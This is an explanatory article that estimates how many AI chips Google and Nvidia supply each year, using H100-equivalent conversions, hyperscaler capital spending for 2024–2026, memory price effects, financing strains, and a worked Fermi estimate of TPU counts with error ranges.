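# How many AI chips Google and Nvidia supply each year, what hyperscalers spend on them, and what this implies for the growth of AI compute

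## What are these chips, and how is computing power counted?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the mathematical models behind systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its accelerators graphics processing units (GPUs) because they descend from gaming chips. Google designs its own, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Many of these chips go to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, known as hyperscalers because they run data centers on the largest scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of chip sales, tracks five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and estimates that they account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity.

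The amount of computing capacity and its growth rate limit how many AI models companies can train and how many people can use them. Google does not publish how many TPUs it obtains, and Nvidia only occasionally discloses its GPU totals. Outsiders therefore use the financial figures that companies must report to estimate the number of chips, and then their computing power. Each step requires defining what is being counted, and a careless definition can double or halve the result.

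### What an accelerator does

A neural network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weights. To produce a word of text, the computer multiplies these tables by other tables, which takes billions of multiplications and additions. Most of these operations don't depend on one another, so a chip can do thousands at once. Training (adjusting the weights on example data) and inference (running the finished model for users) both consist mostly of this work.

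GPUs and TPUs divide it up differently. The H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 132 near-identical processors. Each contains four "Tensor Cores" for multiplying tables, beside general-purpose units that can also run, say, a physics simulation. Little of the graphics chip remains: when Nvidia (2022) introduced the H100, it noted that only two of the chip's 66 processor pairs could still draw graphics. A TPU has fewer and much larger parts. Google Cloud's *TPU v6e* describes a chip with a single core, which holds two grids of 256 by 256 multipliers. Google calls the design a systolic array. As Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* explains, the chip reads data once and passes it from one arithmetic unit to the next, without going back to memory at every step. (Google calls the whole core a "TensorCore". A TPU v6e has one and an H100 has 528 Tensor Cores, so core counts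 are useless for comparing the two.)

The difference in how the two companies sell their chips matters more for counting. Nvidia sells to anyone export rules allow, in boards of eight GPUs or whole racks of 72. Google long used its TPUs only for its own products and for hourly rental through its cloud business. TPU v7, also known as Ironwood, is the first that Google sells for other companies to run their own inference on, according to the *AI inference glossary* by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Google also still buys from Nvidia. Its head of AI hardware said in April 2026 that Google was among the first buyers of Nvidia's newest rack, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Google's spending on accelerators therefore includes Nvidia chips as well as TPUs.

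Google and Nvidia both rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to make their processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. An H100 has five stacks. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one finished part. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main process for it is CoWoS. Nvidia designs its own chips. For TPUs, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), Google sets the overall architecture, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design, places the orders with TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Broadcom's accounts therefore contain a rough record of Google's purchases.

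That record is getting less complete. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, joined Broadcom for the eighth TPU generation, which Google announced in April 2026. This ended Broadcom's exclusive role, which it had held since 2015, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. Early reports said that Broadcom was responsible for the training chip, the TPU 8t, and that MediaTek had the lead on the inference chip, the TPU 8i. But Broadcom may supply the 8i as well, because Seyfferth (2026), in *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen*, reported that Google had cut its 2027 orders of that chip from Broadcom by about a million. Google will add more partners, according to Liu (2026), in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*.

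### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

A million TPU v6e chips and a million of Nvidia's latest GPUs provide very different amounts of computing power. To compare chips, Epoch AI divides each one's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of one H100, which gives its value in H100-equivalents (H100e). An 8-bit operation uses numbers that are eight bits long. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI chose 8-bit because AI companies now use it widely for inference and the major labs use it for training.

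The H100e measure uses the H100's ordinary, or "dense", rate of 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) in FP8, an 8-bit format. Nvidia's specifications list twice that, 3,958 teraFLOPS, because they include the speedup from "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros that sit in a regular pattern in the weights.

Nvidia lists a board of eight B200s, from the next generation, Blackwell, at 72 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is 1,000 teraFLOPS). That is 9 petaFLOPS per GPU, or 4.5 after halving for sparsity. Dividing 4,500 teraFLOPS by the H100's 1,979 gives 2.27 H100e. The later B300 has the same rate on a board of eight and a slightly higher one in the Nvidia GB300 rack, which reaches 720 petaFLOPS with 72 GPUs. The engineer Glenn Lockwood lists dense and sparse rates for both versions of the B300, and the dense rates are half the sparse ones.

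Google's figures don't need to be halved. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 4,614 teraFLOPS per chip, or 2.33 H100e, which matches Epoch AI's ratio of about 2.3.

| Chip | Published 8-bit peak | Dense rate per chip (teraFLOPS) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3,958 teraFLOPS, sparse | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| TPU v6e | 1,836 trillion operations per second | 1,836 | 0.93 |
| B200 | 72 petaFLOPS for eight, sparse | 4,500 | 2.27 |
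| TPU v7 | 4,614 teraFLOPS | 4,614 | 2.33 |
| B300 in a GB300 rack | 720 petaFLOPS for 72, sparse | 5,000 | 2.53 |
| Rubin | 17.5 petaFLOPS, dense | 17,500 | 8.84 |

Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, is now ramping up to full production. Unlike with Blackwell, Nvidia publishes the dense FP8 rate for Rubin, so halving the published figure would understate the chip's computing power by half.

The table uses two 8-bit formats, FP8 for floating-point numbers and INT8 for whole numbers, because either can be used to calculate H100e. TPU v6e has no fast FP8 mode. Google lists it at 918 teraFLOPS in that format, which would count as 0.46 H100e. The B300 is instead slow in INT8, because Nvidia cut that rate to about one twenty-fourth of the B200's.

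*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives peak 4-bit rates of 12.6 petaFLOPS for the TPU 8t and 10.1 for the TPU 8i. Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit numbers double the throughput of the 8t's multiplier grid. If the 8-bit rate is half the 4-bit rate on both chips, the 8t comes to about 3.2 H100e and the 8i to about 2.6.

### What peak operations leave out

Epoch AI calls the H100e an "imperfect proxy". For example, the TPU v6e nearly matches the H100 in rated computing speed, but it has only 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory to the H100's 80, and reads from it half as fast. When a model answers a user, the chip has to fetch weights from memory for every new word, and its multipliers are often idle until the data arrives. More memory reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Google warns that memory can still be a bottleneck on the TPU v7, which has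 192 gigabytes.

Large models also run on many chips at once, and those chips must exchange results. The TPU 8i has a new network layout that cuts the longest route between any two chips in a group of 1,024 from 16 hops to seven. Gupta and Mugazambi say this reduces delay by up to 50% for communication-heavy work, but it does not change the chip's H100e value.

The choice of number format can matter more than either. Epoch AI argues that it usually makes little difference, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, but Rubin is an exception. SemiAnalysis points out that Rubin has about 3.5 times the dense 8-bit rate of the Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack, but only about 1.6 times the 16-bit rate. By Nvidia's specifications, one Rubin equals nearly nine H100s in 8-bit work and about four in 16-bit work. As Rubin takes over Nvidia's sales, total H100e will rise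 faster than the capacity for any training that still needs 16-bit numbers.

In practice, a chip reaches only part of its peak speed. Google calls the time a cluster spends on productive training "goodput", excluding delays in moving data, hardware resets and pauses to save progress. Even during productive time, the multipliers may be waiting for memory or for other chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated the revenue from a gigawatt of GPUs as if they were fully used all year, an assumption that Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, treats as a joke.

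Measured costs can differ widely from what the table would suggest. Nvidia cites SemiAnalysis tests from April 2026 in which a B200 produced text from one open model at about $0.02 per million tokens (fragments of words), against $0.09 on an H100. The B200 was therefore 4.5 times cheaper per token, although its peak speed is only 2.27 times the H100's. The two chips ran different software, so the hardware may not account for the whole difference. SemiAnalysis' glossary compares three chips that are within about 11% of one another in H100e. At the same speed per user and in the same number format, a million tokens cost $0.181 on TPU v7, $0.222 on a B200 and $0.276 on a B300. These costs depend on the price of the hardware as well as its speed, so they cannot replace the H100e, but they are a reason to be cautious about small differences in it. A total in H100e measures how much hardware exists,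 and the useful work that hardware does has to be estimated separately.

### Four traps in counting

Shipments are the chips delivered in a period, and the installed stock is all the chips delivered so far that are still in use. The two can grow at different rates. If a company receives one million chips in its first year and two million in its second, its annual shipments double but its stock triples. Epoch AI's running totals are cumulative shipments, because they do not subtract retired chips. You et al. estimate that a GPU typically lasts three to six years, so a few from 2022 may already be out of use. Treating the totals as installed stock causes only a small error for now, because recent deliveries are far larger than old ones.

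A finished accelerator may also hold more than one die, or single piece of silicon, and a Blackwell GPU has two. When Huang spoke in late 2025 of six million Blackwell GPUs shipped, he was counting dies, so the figure meant three million GPUs in the usual sense. Nvidia had announced this way of counting earlier that year, when it named the coming Rubin rack "NVL144" although it would hold 72 packages, according to HotHardware's *Nvidia Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*. In January 2026 it went back to "NVL72", Lockwood notes. TPU v7 is also easy to double-count, because each chip has two compute dies and appears to software as two devices. Every value in the table above is per package, so multiplying it by the number of dies would double the computing power of these two-die chips.

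A chip may not be used until months after it leaves the factory, because it must be delivered, installed, powered and tested. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, though its TPU figures track what Broadcom has produced. Lockwood reports that Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024. The first OpenAI model trained even partly on such racks, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, and the first trained wholly on them, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in February 2026. That lag of 14 to 16 months includes the training itself and starts from a very early rack, so it overstates the typical delay in switching chips on. Even so, it is a reason not to expect this year's shipments to show up in this year's models.

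The companies' fiscal years don't match calendar years. Nvidia's ends in late January and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2025 is very nearly calendar 2024. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware and related services was $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. That figure would be far too low for calendar 2025, since revenue in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026 alone was $111.0 billion. Broadcom's fiscal 2025 ended on November 2, 2025, about two months before the calendar year. Epoch AI converts both companies' sales to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. When sales are growing, this assumption dates some chips slightly too early.

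### From money to computing power

Two formulas connect spending with capacity:

number of chips = money spent × share spent on accelerators ÷ price per chip

computing power in H100e = number of chips × H100e per chip

The figure for chip spending can come from the buyers' accounts or the sellers'. Hyperscalers report capital expenditure (capex), their spending on long-lived assets, but this also pays for land, buildings, cooling and ordinary servers, so the share that goes to accelerators has to be estimated. Sellers' accounts measure chip sales more directly. Nvidia reports its computing revenue every quarter, but how that revenue divides among GPU models and what each model sells for are unknown. Estimating TPU sales takes more steps. You et al. begin with Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, take the 65 to 70% that Broadcom attributes to custom accelerators (which it calls XPUs), and estimate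 Google's part of that. TPUs have no published price list, so they estimate the price by adding up what a TPU costs to make and allowing for Broadcom's profit.

Dividing money by price gives the number of chips only if both figures cover the same goods. The price of a 72-GPU rack divided by 72 includes other processors, switches and cables as well as GPUs, so dividing GPU revenue by it gives too few chips. You et al. leave networking out of their TPU price because Broadcom records networking revenue separately.

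Errors in the figures being divided carry over to the estimated number of chips. For example, if the true price is 25% higher than assumed, the true number of chips is 20% lower than estimated. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it.

The last step, converting chips to H100e, can change the measured growth rate even when the chip count is right. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their total computing power doubled to two million H100e because the average chip was about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter.

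## How much do the hyperscalers spend, and how much of it buys accelerators?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $250 billion on capital expenditure in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of the companies' results (Fitzgerald, 2026).

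| Capex, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | 2026 guidance, start of year | 2026 guidance, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 45.2 | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 250 | 413 | 210 | over 640 | 720–740 |

The 2024 and 2025 columns give the spending the companies reported, with totals rounded separately. The 2026 columns follow Fitzgerald. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its yearly figures here are sums of calendar quarters.

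The companies don't all define capex the same way. Microsoft and Meta include finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Of Microsoft's $45.2 billion of capex in the third quarter, $39.4 billion was cash spending, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes finance leases, but Amazon's guidance of $220 billion covers only cash spending.

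The four companies had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance implies another $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter. Meta would have to spend at least $49 billion, 41% more than in the third quarter, and Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion. Both could fall short if suppliers deliver late. Microsoft has already cut its figure for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies delivered data center capacity late. Such delays mostly move spending into the next year.

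### How expectations for 2026 rose

Forecasters expected much less at the start of the year. Introl (2026), a data center contractor, projected $602 billion for five companies, the four above plus Oracle, which would have been growth of 36%. In February, after most of the companies had announced their plans, *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026) put the same five at $660–690 billion. By July the four companies without Oracle were planning to spend $720–745 billion. That would be growth of about 77% over 2025, roughly twice the rate Introl projected for the five.

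The forecasts for Alphabet were the furthest off. Analysts expected it to spend $115–120 billion in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026). Alphabet then announced $175–185 billion, and later raised the range to $180–190 billion and, in July, to $195–205 billion. Just before the July announcement, analysts' average forecast had risen to $187.8 billion (S&P Global, 2026), still below the new range.

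No company has given a number for 2027. Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, which would be growth of 35 to 39%. The research firm TrendForce forecasts faster growth of 60% for nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese firms, from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce had previously forecast 50%.

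### What the money buys

Alphabet gives the clearest breakdown. In July 2026 it said that about 60% of its planned spending would go to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment. For the third quarter it grouped networking with servers instead, giving 65% for those two and 35% for data centers. Both splits fit a constant mix of about 60% servers, 5% networking and 35% data centers, so the increase from 60% to 65% is not evidence that Alphabet is shifting its spending toward chips.

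Microsoft is spending a growing share of its capex on short-lived assets, mainly processors of all kinds, rather than long-lived ones such as buildings. In the third quarter of 2025, roughly half of its $34.9 billion went to CPUs (ordinary processors) and GPUs, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). A year later, the short-lived share was about three-quarters of $45.2 billion, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). Total capex rose by 30%, while spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. Anyone who estimated Microsoft's chip purchases as a fixed share of total capex would have missed most of that increase.

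None of the four companies publishes how much of its server spending goes to accelerators. Servers also contain CPUs, memory, storage and power equipment, and many have no accelerator. Alphabet's 60% server share is therefore an upper limit on its accelerator share, which must be well below that.

Nvidia's sales give a rough lower limit on the share of capex that buys accelerators. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Nvidia's AI computing revenue for fiscal 2025 was about $102 billion, and half of that, $51 billion, is about 20% of what the four hyperscalers spent in calendar 2024. For 2025, revenue of $111.0 billion in three quarters is equivalent to $148 billion a year, and half of that, $74 billion, is about 18% of the hyperscalers' capex of $413 billion. Nvidia's largest customers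 may include Oracle, which would make these percentages slightly too high for the four. But these percentages also leave out Google's TPUs, Amazon's own accelerators and everything the companies buy from AMD.

Adding those chips would bring the share for 2025 to perhaps 25 or 30%, and Microsoft's shift toward short-lived assets suggests that it has risen since. A range of 30 to 45% seems reasonable for 2026, though this is a judgment. With capex of $730 billion, the four companies would be spending between $220 billion and $330 billion on accelerators.

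### Dearer memory

Part of the increase in spending pays for higher prices, most notably for memory, and adds no computing power. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says that about 30% of the large technology companies' 2026 capex goes to memory. He also estimates that memory makes up half the cost of an accelerator, so the 30% overlaps with the share spent on accelerators. Subtracting memory from server spending therefore does not give the amount spent on accelerators.

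Patel says that the price of ordinary memory had roughly tripled, from $3–4 per gigabyte to about $12. At the time, forecasts for the four companies' capex stood at about $600 billion, of which memory would account for $180 billion. If all the memory the hyperscalers buy had tripled in price, it would have cost $60 billion at the old prices. The other $120 billion, a fifth of all capex, would be due to the price increase.

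The actual effect is probably smaller, because buyers of AI hardware often have long contracts, which delay price increases. But even if only a tenth of 2026 capex is memory inflation, spending at constant prices is growing by about 59% instead of 77%. Microsoft has confirmed that higher memory and storage costs explain part of the increase in its spending on short-lived assets, but hasn't said how much. In March, Patel expected memory prices to double again. If they do, capex growth will overstate the growth in computing power in 2027 too.

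### Why a year's capex is not a year's compute

In the same interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked where the $600 billion was going, since it seemed to be far more than the year's new capacity would cost. Data center capacity is usually measured by the electric power it can draw, and renting a gigawatt of AI computing costs $10–13 billion a year. At that price, $600 billion would rent close to 50 gigawatts for a year. Dylan Patel expected the whole United States to add only about 20 gigawatts in 2026, and part of that belonged to companies other than the big four.

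Dylan Patel answered that some of the money spent in 2026 pays for capacity that will open later. He gave the example of Google, which was then expected to spend about $180 billion. A large part of that was going to deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029, data center construction for 2027, and down payments on electricity contracts. Similarly, some of the capacity opening in 2026 was paid for in 2025.

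These two effects cancel out when spending is constant, but not when it is growing quickly. If, for example, a quarter of each year's capex pays for the following year's capacity, the four companies' 2026 capacity would receive $103 billion from 2025 capex and three-quarters of 2026's $730 billion. The total would be about $650 billion, 11% less than 2026 capex. Prepayment on this scale can't explain a gap between 50 gigawatts and fewer than 20.

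Most of the gap comes from comparing a purchase with a rental. A year's rent covers one year's use of a data center, while capex buys equipment that works for five years or more. Later in the interview, Dylan Patel said that Anthropic was then running on computing that would rent for $13–14 billion a year, and that its suppliers had spent about $50 billion to build it. Each dollar of yearly rent therefore takes about $3.70 of capex. Dividing $600 billion by 3.7 gives $162 billion of yearly rent, which is 12 to 16 gigawatts at $10–13 billion per gigawatt.

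This result is compatible with the 20 gigawatts for the whole country. Patel put total American data center investment for the year at nearly a trillion dollars, which by the same method would pay for 21 to 27 gigawatts. Deposits and early construction could explain the small remaining difference. All these numbers are round figures from a conversation, so the agreement is only approximate.

### Computing power outside capex

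Capex can also understate the computing power a company uses, because companies rent capacity that others have built. Meta, for example, owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Its partners pay the other 80%, about $33 billion, and Meta will lease the sites starting in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet builds most of its data centers but leases some. It has also turned to outside suppliers such as SpaceX as an expensive stopgap for large customers, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

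AI developers also rent chips. OpenAI rents them from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as well as from Oracle and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out GPUs. The four hyperscalers' capex does not cover the chips in Oracle's and CoreWeave's data centers. Adding Oracle's and CoreWeave's capex would include those chips, but adding their rental income as well would count the same chips twice.

Capex also excludes the TPUs that Google intends to sell, which count as inventory. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), and the company said its TPU business was one reason for the increase. Google expects much higher revenue from TPU sales in 2027, so its capex will then cover a smaller share of the TPUs it obtains.

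### Can the spending continue?

This spending has strained free cash flow, the cash that a company's operations bring in minus its capex. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the past twelve months was $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion, leaving a deficit of $9.1 billion. Data centers account for only part of that deficit. Inventory, unpaid customer bills, taxes and similar items used up $17.4 billion of cash, after contributing $3.8 billion a year earlier. If they had contributed $3.8 billion again, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. Meta's deficit was $2.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Meta (2026) reported a 37%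 fall in operating income, but Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes part of the pressure on its profit to legal settlements.

Profits also don't yet reflect most of what the companies have spent. They spread a server's cost over its expected life, which Alphabet puts at about six years. Alphabet's depreciation, the part of past spending it charges against profit, was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, less than a sixth of its capex. That charge will keep growing for years even if spending stops rising.

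Hyperscalers increasingly pay with outside money. In the third quarter Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion, sold $12.4 billion of new shares and bought back none. The large cloud companies raised $108 billion of debt in 2025, according to The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online guide. It also cites projections by Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan that the technology sector may need $1.5 trillion of new debt over the coming years.

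Alphabet's operations brought in about $180 billion over the past twelve months. If that grew by 13%, the rate for the first nine months of 2026, it would reach about $203 billion. In March Dylan Patel spoke of Google spending $300 billion on capex in 2027. To spend that much, Alphabet would need roughly $100 billion from elsewhere. That is a large sum, but raising it is possible, as Alphabet raised $41 billion in the third quarter alone.

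#### The case that it can

Customers have already signed contracts for much of the new capacity. Google Cloud's backlog of signed orders was above $500 billion in July, according to 财联社's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026). Microsoft's backlog, which covers all its commercial products and not only AI, was $677 billion at the end of September, 73% more than a year earlier. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose by 48%, and Microsoft says it still can't meet demand.

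Older chips have also kept their value better than skeptics expected. The investor Michael Burry has argued that a GPU is worth using for three years or less, which would mean companies are understating their costs. Patel disagrees, and has seen AI companies sign two- or three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour for H100s that were already about two years old. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. Newer AI models get more useful work out of the same chip, so it can earn more even after faster chips appear.

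#### The case that it can't

Much of the contracted demand comes from a few customers. Patel says Anthropic and OpenAI are the biggest customers of all these data center builders. Both have relied on investors to help pay for computing, and their contracts would be worth less if they could no longer raise money. New orders may also be slowing. Microsoft's commercial bookings fell by 12% in the third quarter, although one very large Azure order had inflated the figure a year earlier.

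Dubach estimates in *AI Capex Arms Race* that direct AI revenue covers only roughly 15% of AI capex. Dubach cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its spending but earns only $50–100 billion. Dubach adds that the cost of running a model of a given quality is falling so fast that existing GPUs may lose their value before their owners have finished paying for them.

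The 15% makes the problem look worse than it is, because it compares one year of revenue with spending on equipment that will earn money for several years. Anthropic's suppliers would collect $65–70 billion in rent over five years on their $50 billion of capex, before running costs. Revenue was also growing very fast when Patel spoke, with Anthropic at an annual rate of $20 billion after adding $6 billion in February alone. But the rents depend on a shortage of chips, so they support the spending only while the shortage lasts. If supply were unlimited, Patel says, an H100 would rent for about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 once Rubin was widely available, and its owner would lose money at either price.

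#### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more doubtful about AI spending in autumn 2026. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 13% on October 29, the day after it published its results, erasing more than $500 billion of market value. Capex was not the only cause, because advertising revenue was also below estimates (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow*, 2026). The sell-off then spread, as investors worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026).

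The four companies published their latest guidance before share prices fell in November, so it doesn't show whether they have since changed their plans. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling stock, and nervous lenders may ask for higher interest. This would probably affect companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave most. Patel recalls that their shares fell in late 2025, when investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for the capacity it had ordered, and that the worry faded once OpenAI raised more money.

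Alphabet would find it hard to cut spending quickly. It has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and has another $152 billion of obligations, mainly for leases that have not yet begun. Some of these commitments run past 2031 (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). Such commitments exceed $3 trillion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), though that article was written by AI.

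These contracts and the guidance from Alphabet and Amazon make it likely that capex will rise again in 2027. Another year of 77% growth is much less likely, as it would bring the four companies' capex to about $1.3 trillion. Epoch AI argues that a faster buildout would require "dramatic economic changes", because AI capex is already approaching $1 trillion a year worldwide. The 35 to 39% growth implied by Fitzgerald's $1 trillion figure is easier to finance, but it still depends on lenders and on AI companies' revenue continuing to grow.

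## How can a few round numbers give an estimate of chips per year?

The number of chips a company buys in a year is roughly its annual spending multiplied by the share that goes to accelerators, divided by the price of one accelerator. Calculations like this, which use rough figures, are called Fermi estimates, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

The four hyperscalers will probably spend $220–330 billion on accelerators in 2026, and the number of chips this buys depends heavily on their price. Epoch AI estimates that the B300 in a GB300 rack sells for $38,000–49,000 and that Google pays about $12,000 for a TPU v7. The money would buy 5–8 million chips if it all went to B300s at $43,000 each, or 18–28 million if it all went to TPUs. The companies buy a mix, so a useful estimate of the number of chips requires some idea of how the spending is split.

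### An example that fails

Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion on capex in 2026, and about 60% of that goes to servers. Dividing the server money by the price of a TPU gives:

$200 billion × 0.6 ÷ $12,000 = 10 million TPUs

At 4,614 teraFLOPS each, they would perform 4.6 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second, which is 23 million H100e.

Ten million TPUs is far too many. Analysts forecast about four million for 2026, according to Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*. Ten million is also more than the research firm Fubon's figure for Nvidia's total 2026 sales, 8.2 million GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*. The four million is uncertain, since analysts had expected only two million before raising their forecasts. But Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, a rate of 3.2 million a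 year, which is much closer to four million than to ten.

Each of the three inputs is reasonable, but combining them is a mistake because the 60% covers everything in Alphabet's servers, while the $12,000 covers only a TPU module.

Part of Google's server spending goes to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. If Google took the same share of Nvidia's 8.2 million GPUs in 2026, it received about 740,000, which would cost $32 billion at $43,000 each.

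A TPU also needs a server, with ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and a rack. Morgan Stanley estimates that selling 500,000 more TPUs would add about $13 billion to Alphabet's revenue, according to GuruFocus' *Alphabet poised for revenue boost as TPU production outlook rises*. That is $26,000 per TPU, more than twice what Google pays for the module. Google sells TPUs as complete systems, and the $26,000 presumably includes its profit, so its own cost per installed TPU is probably between the module price and $26,000. The table below uses an assumed cost of $20,000, including $8,000 for everything except the module.

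Finally, Alphabet doesn't pay for all four million TPUs. Anthropic has ordered some directly from Broadcom, which plans to deliver one gigawatt of them in 2026. Epoch AI converts that to about 600,000 chips, at 1,700 watts each. That leaves 3.4 million for Alphabet to pay for.

| Where Alphabet's $120 billion for servers could go | Calculation | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| TPU modules | 3.4 million × $12,000 | 41 |
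| The rest of the TPU servers | 3.4 million × $8,000 | 27 |
| Nvidia GPUs | 740,000 × $43,000 | 32 |
| Ordinary servers, storage and everything else | remainder | 20 |

The table adds up only because its last line, $20 billion for all of Google's other servers, is whatever is left over. That amount looks low for a year of very expensive memory, so one of the other lines may be too high. Still, the table shows that four million TPUs are compatible with $120 billion of server spending.

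Payments for later years explain less of the gap than one might expect, because the calculation already leaves out the 40% of capex that includes Alphabet's deposits on turbines and buildings. But some server spending probably pays for later capacity, since about a third of Alphabet's planned spending falls in the fourth quarter, and servers it buys in December will mostly start running in 2027.

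The $12,000 price may also be too low because memory has become more expensive. A TPU v7 has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI prices at $10–20 per gigabyte, so memory accounts for $1,900–3,800 of the manufacturing cost of about $5,000. If that memory doubled in price and Broadcom passed on only the extra cost, a TPU would cost $14,000–16,000, and the calculation would give about eight million chips instead of ten million.

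The share of capex spent on accelerators is much harder to find than their price. Four million TPUs at $12,000 would cost $48 billion, or 24% of Alphabet's capex, but that percentage is calculated from the chip count, so it can't be used to check it. In 2025 Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs out of about $90 billion of capex, or 14%. Using 14% for 2026 gives 2.3 million TPUs, about half the analysts' figure. Even with the exact capex and price, and a good figure for last year's share, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of almost two.

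### How errors combine

Suppose each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. In the worst case, all three errors push the result the same way. For example, if the spending and the share are too high and the price is too low, the result is too high by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4.

If the errors are independent, they will usually cancel in part. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and the typical size of several independent errors added together is the square root of the sum of their squares. Three equal errors together are therefore √3 times as large as one, so three errors of a factor of 1.5 combine to a factor of 1.5 to the power of √3, or about 2.0. For an estimate of 10 million chips, the range is 5–20 million if the errors are independent and 3–34 million if they are all in the same direction.

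The four million TPUs that analysts expected lie outside the narrower range. Nearly all of the excess in the Alphabet example came from one input, a share of 60% where about 24% was needed. The factor of 2.0 assumes that no single input is that far off.

Real inputs differ in how uncertain they are, and some are correlated. Epoch AI handles this with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each input's plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this thousands of times. Epoch AI publishes the middle 90% of the results as its interval.

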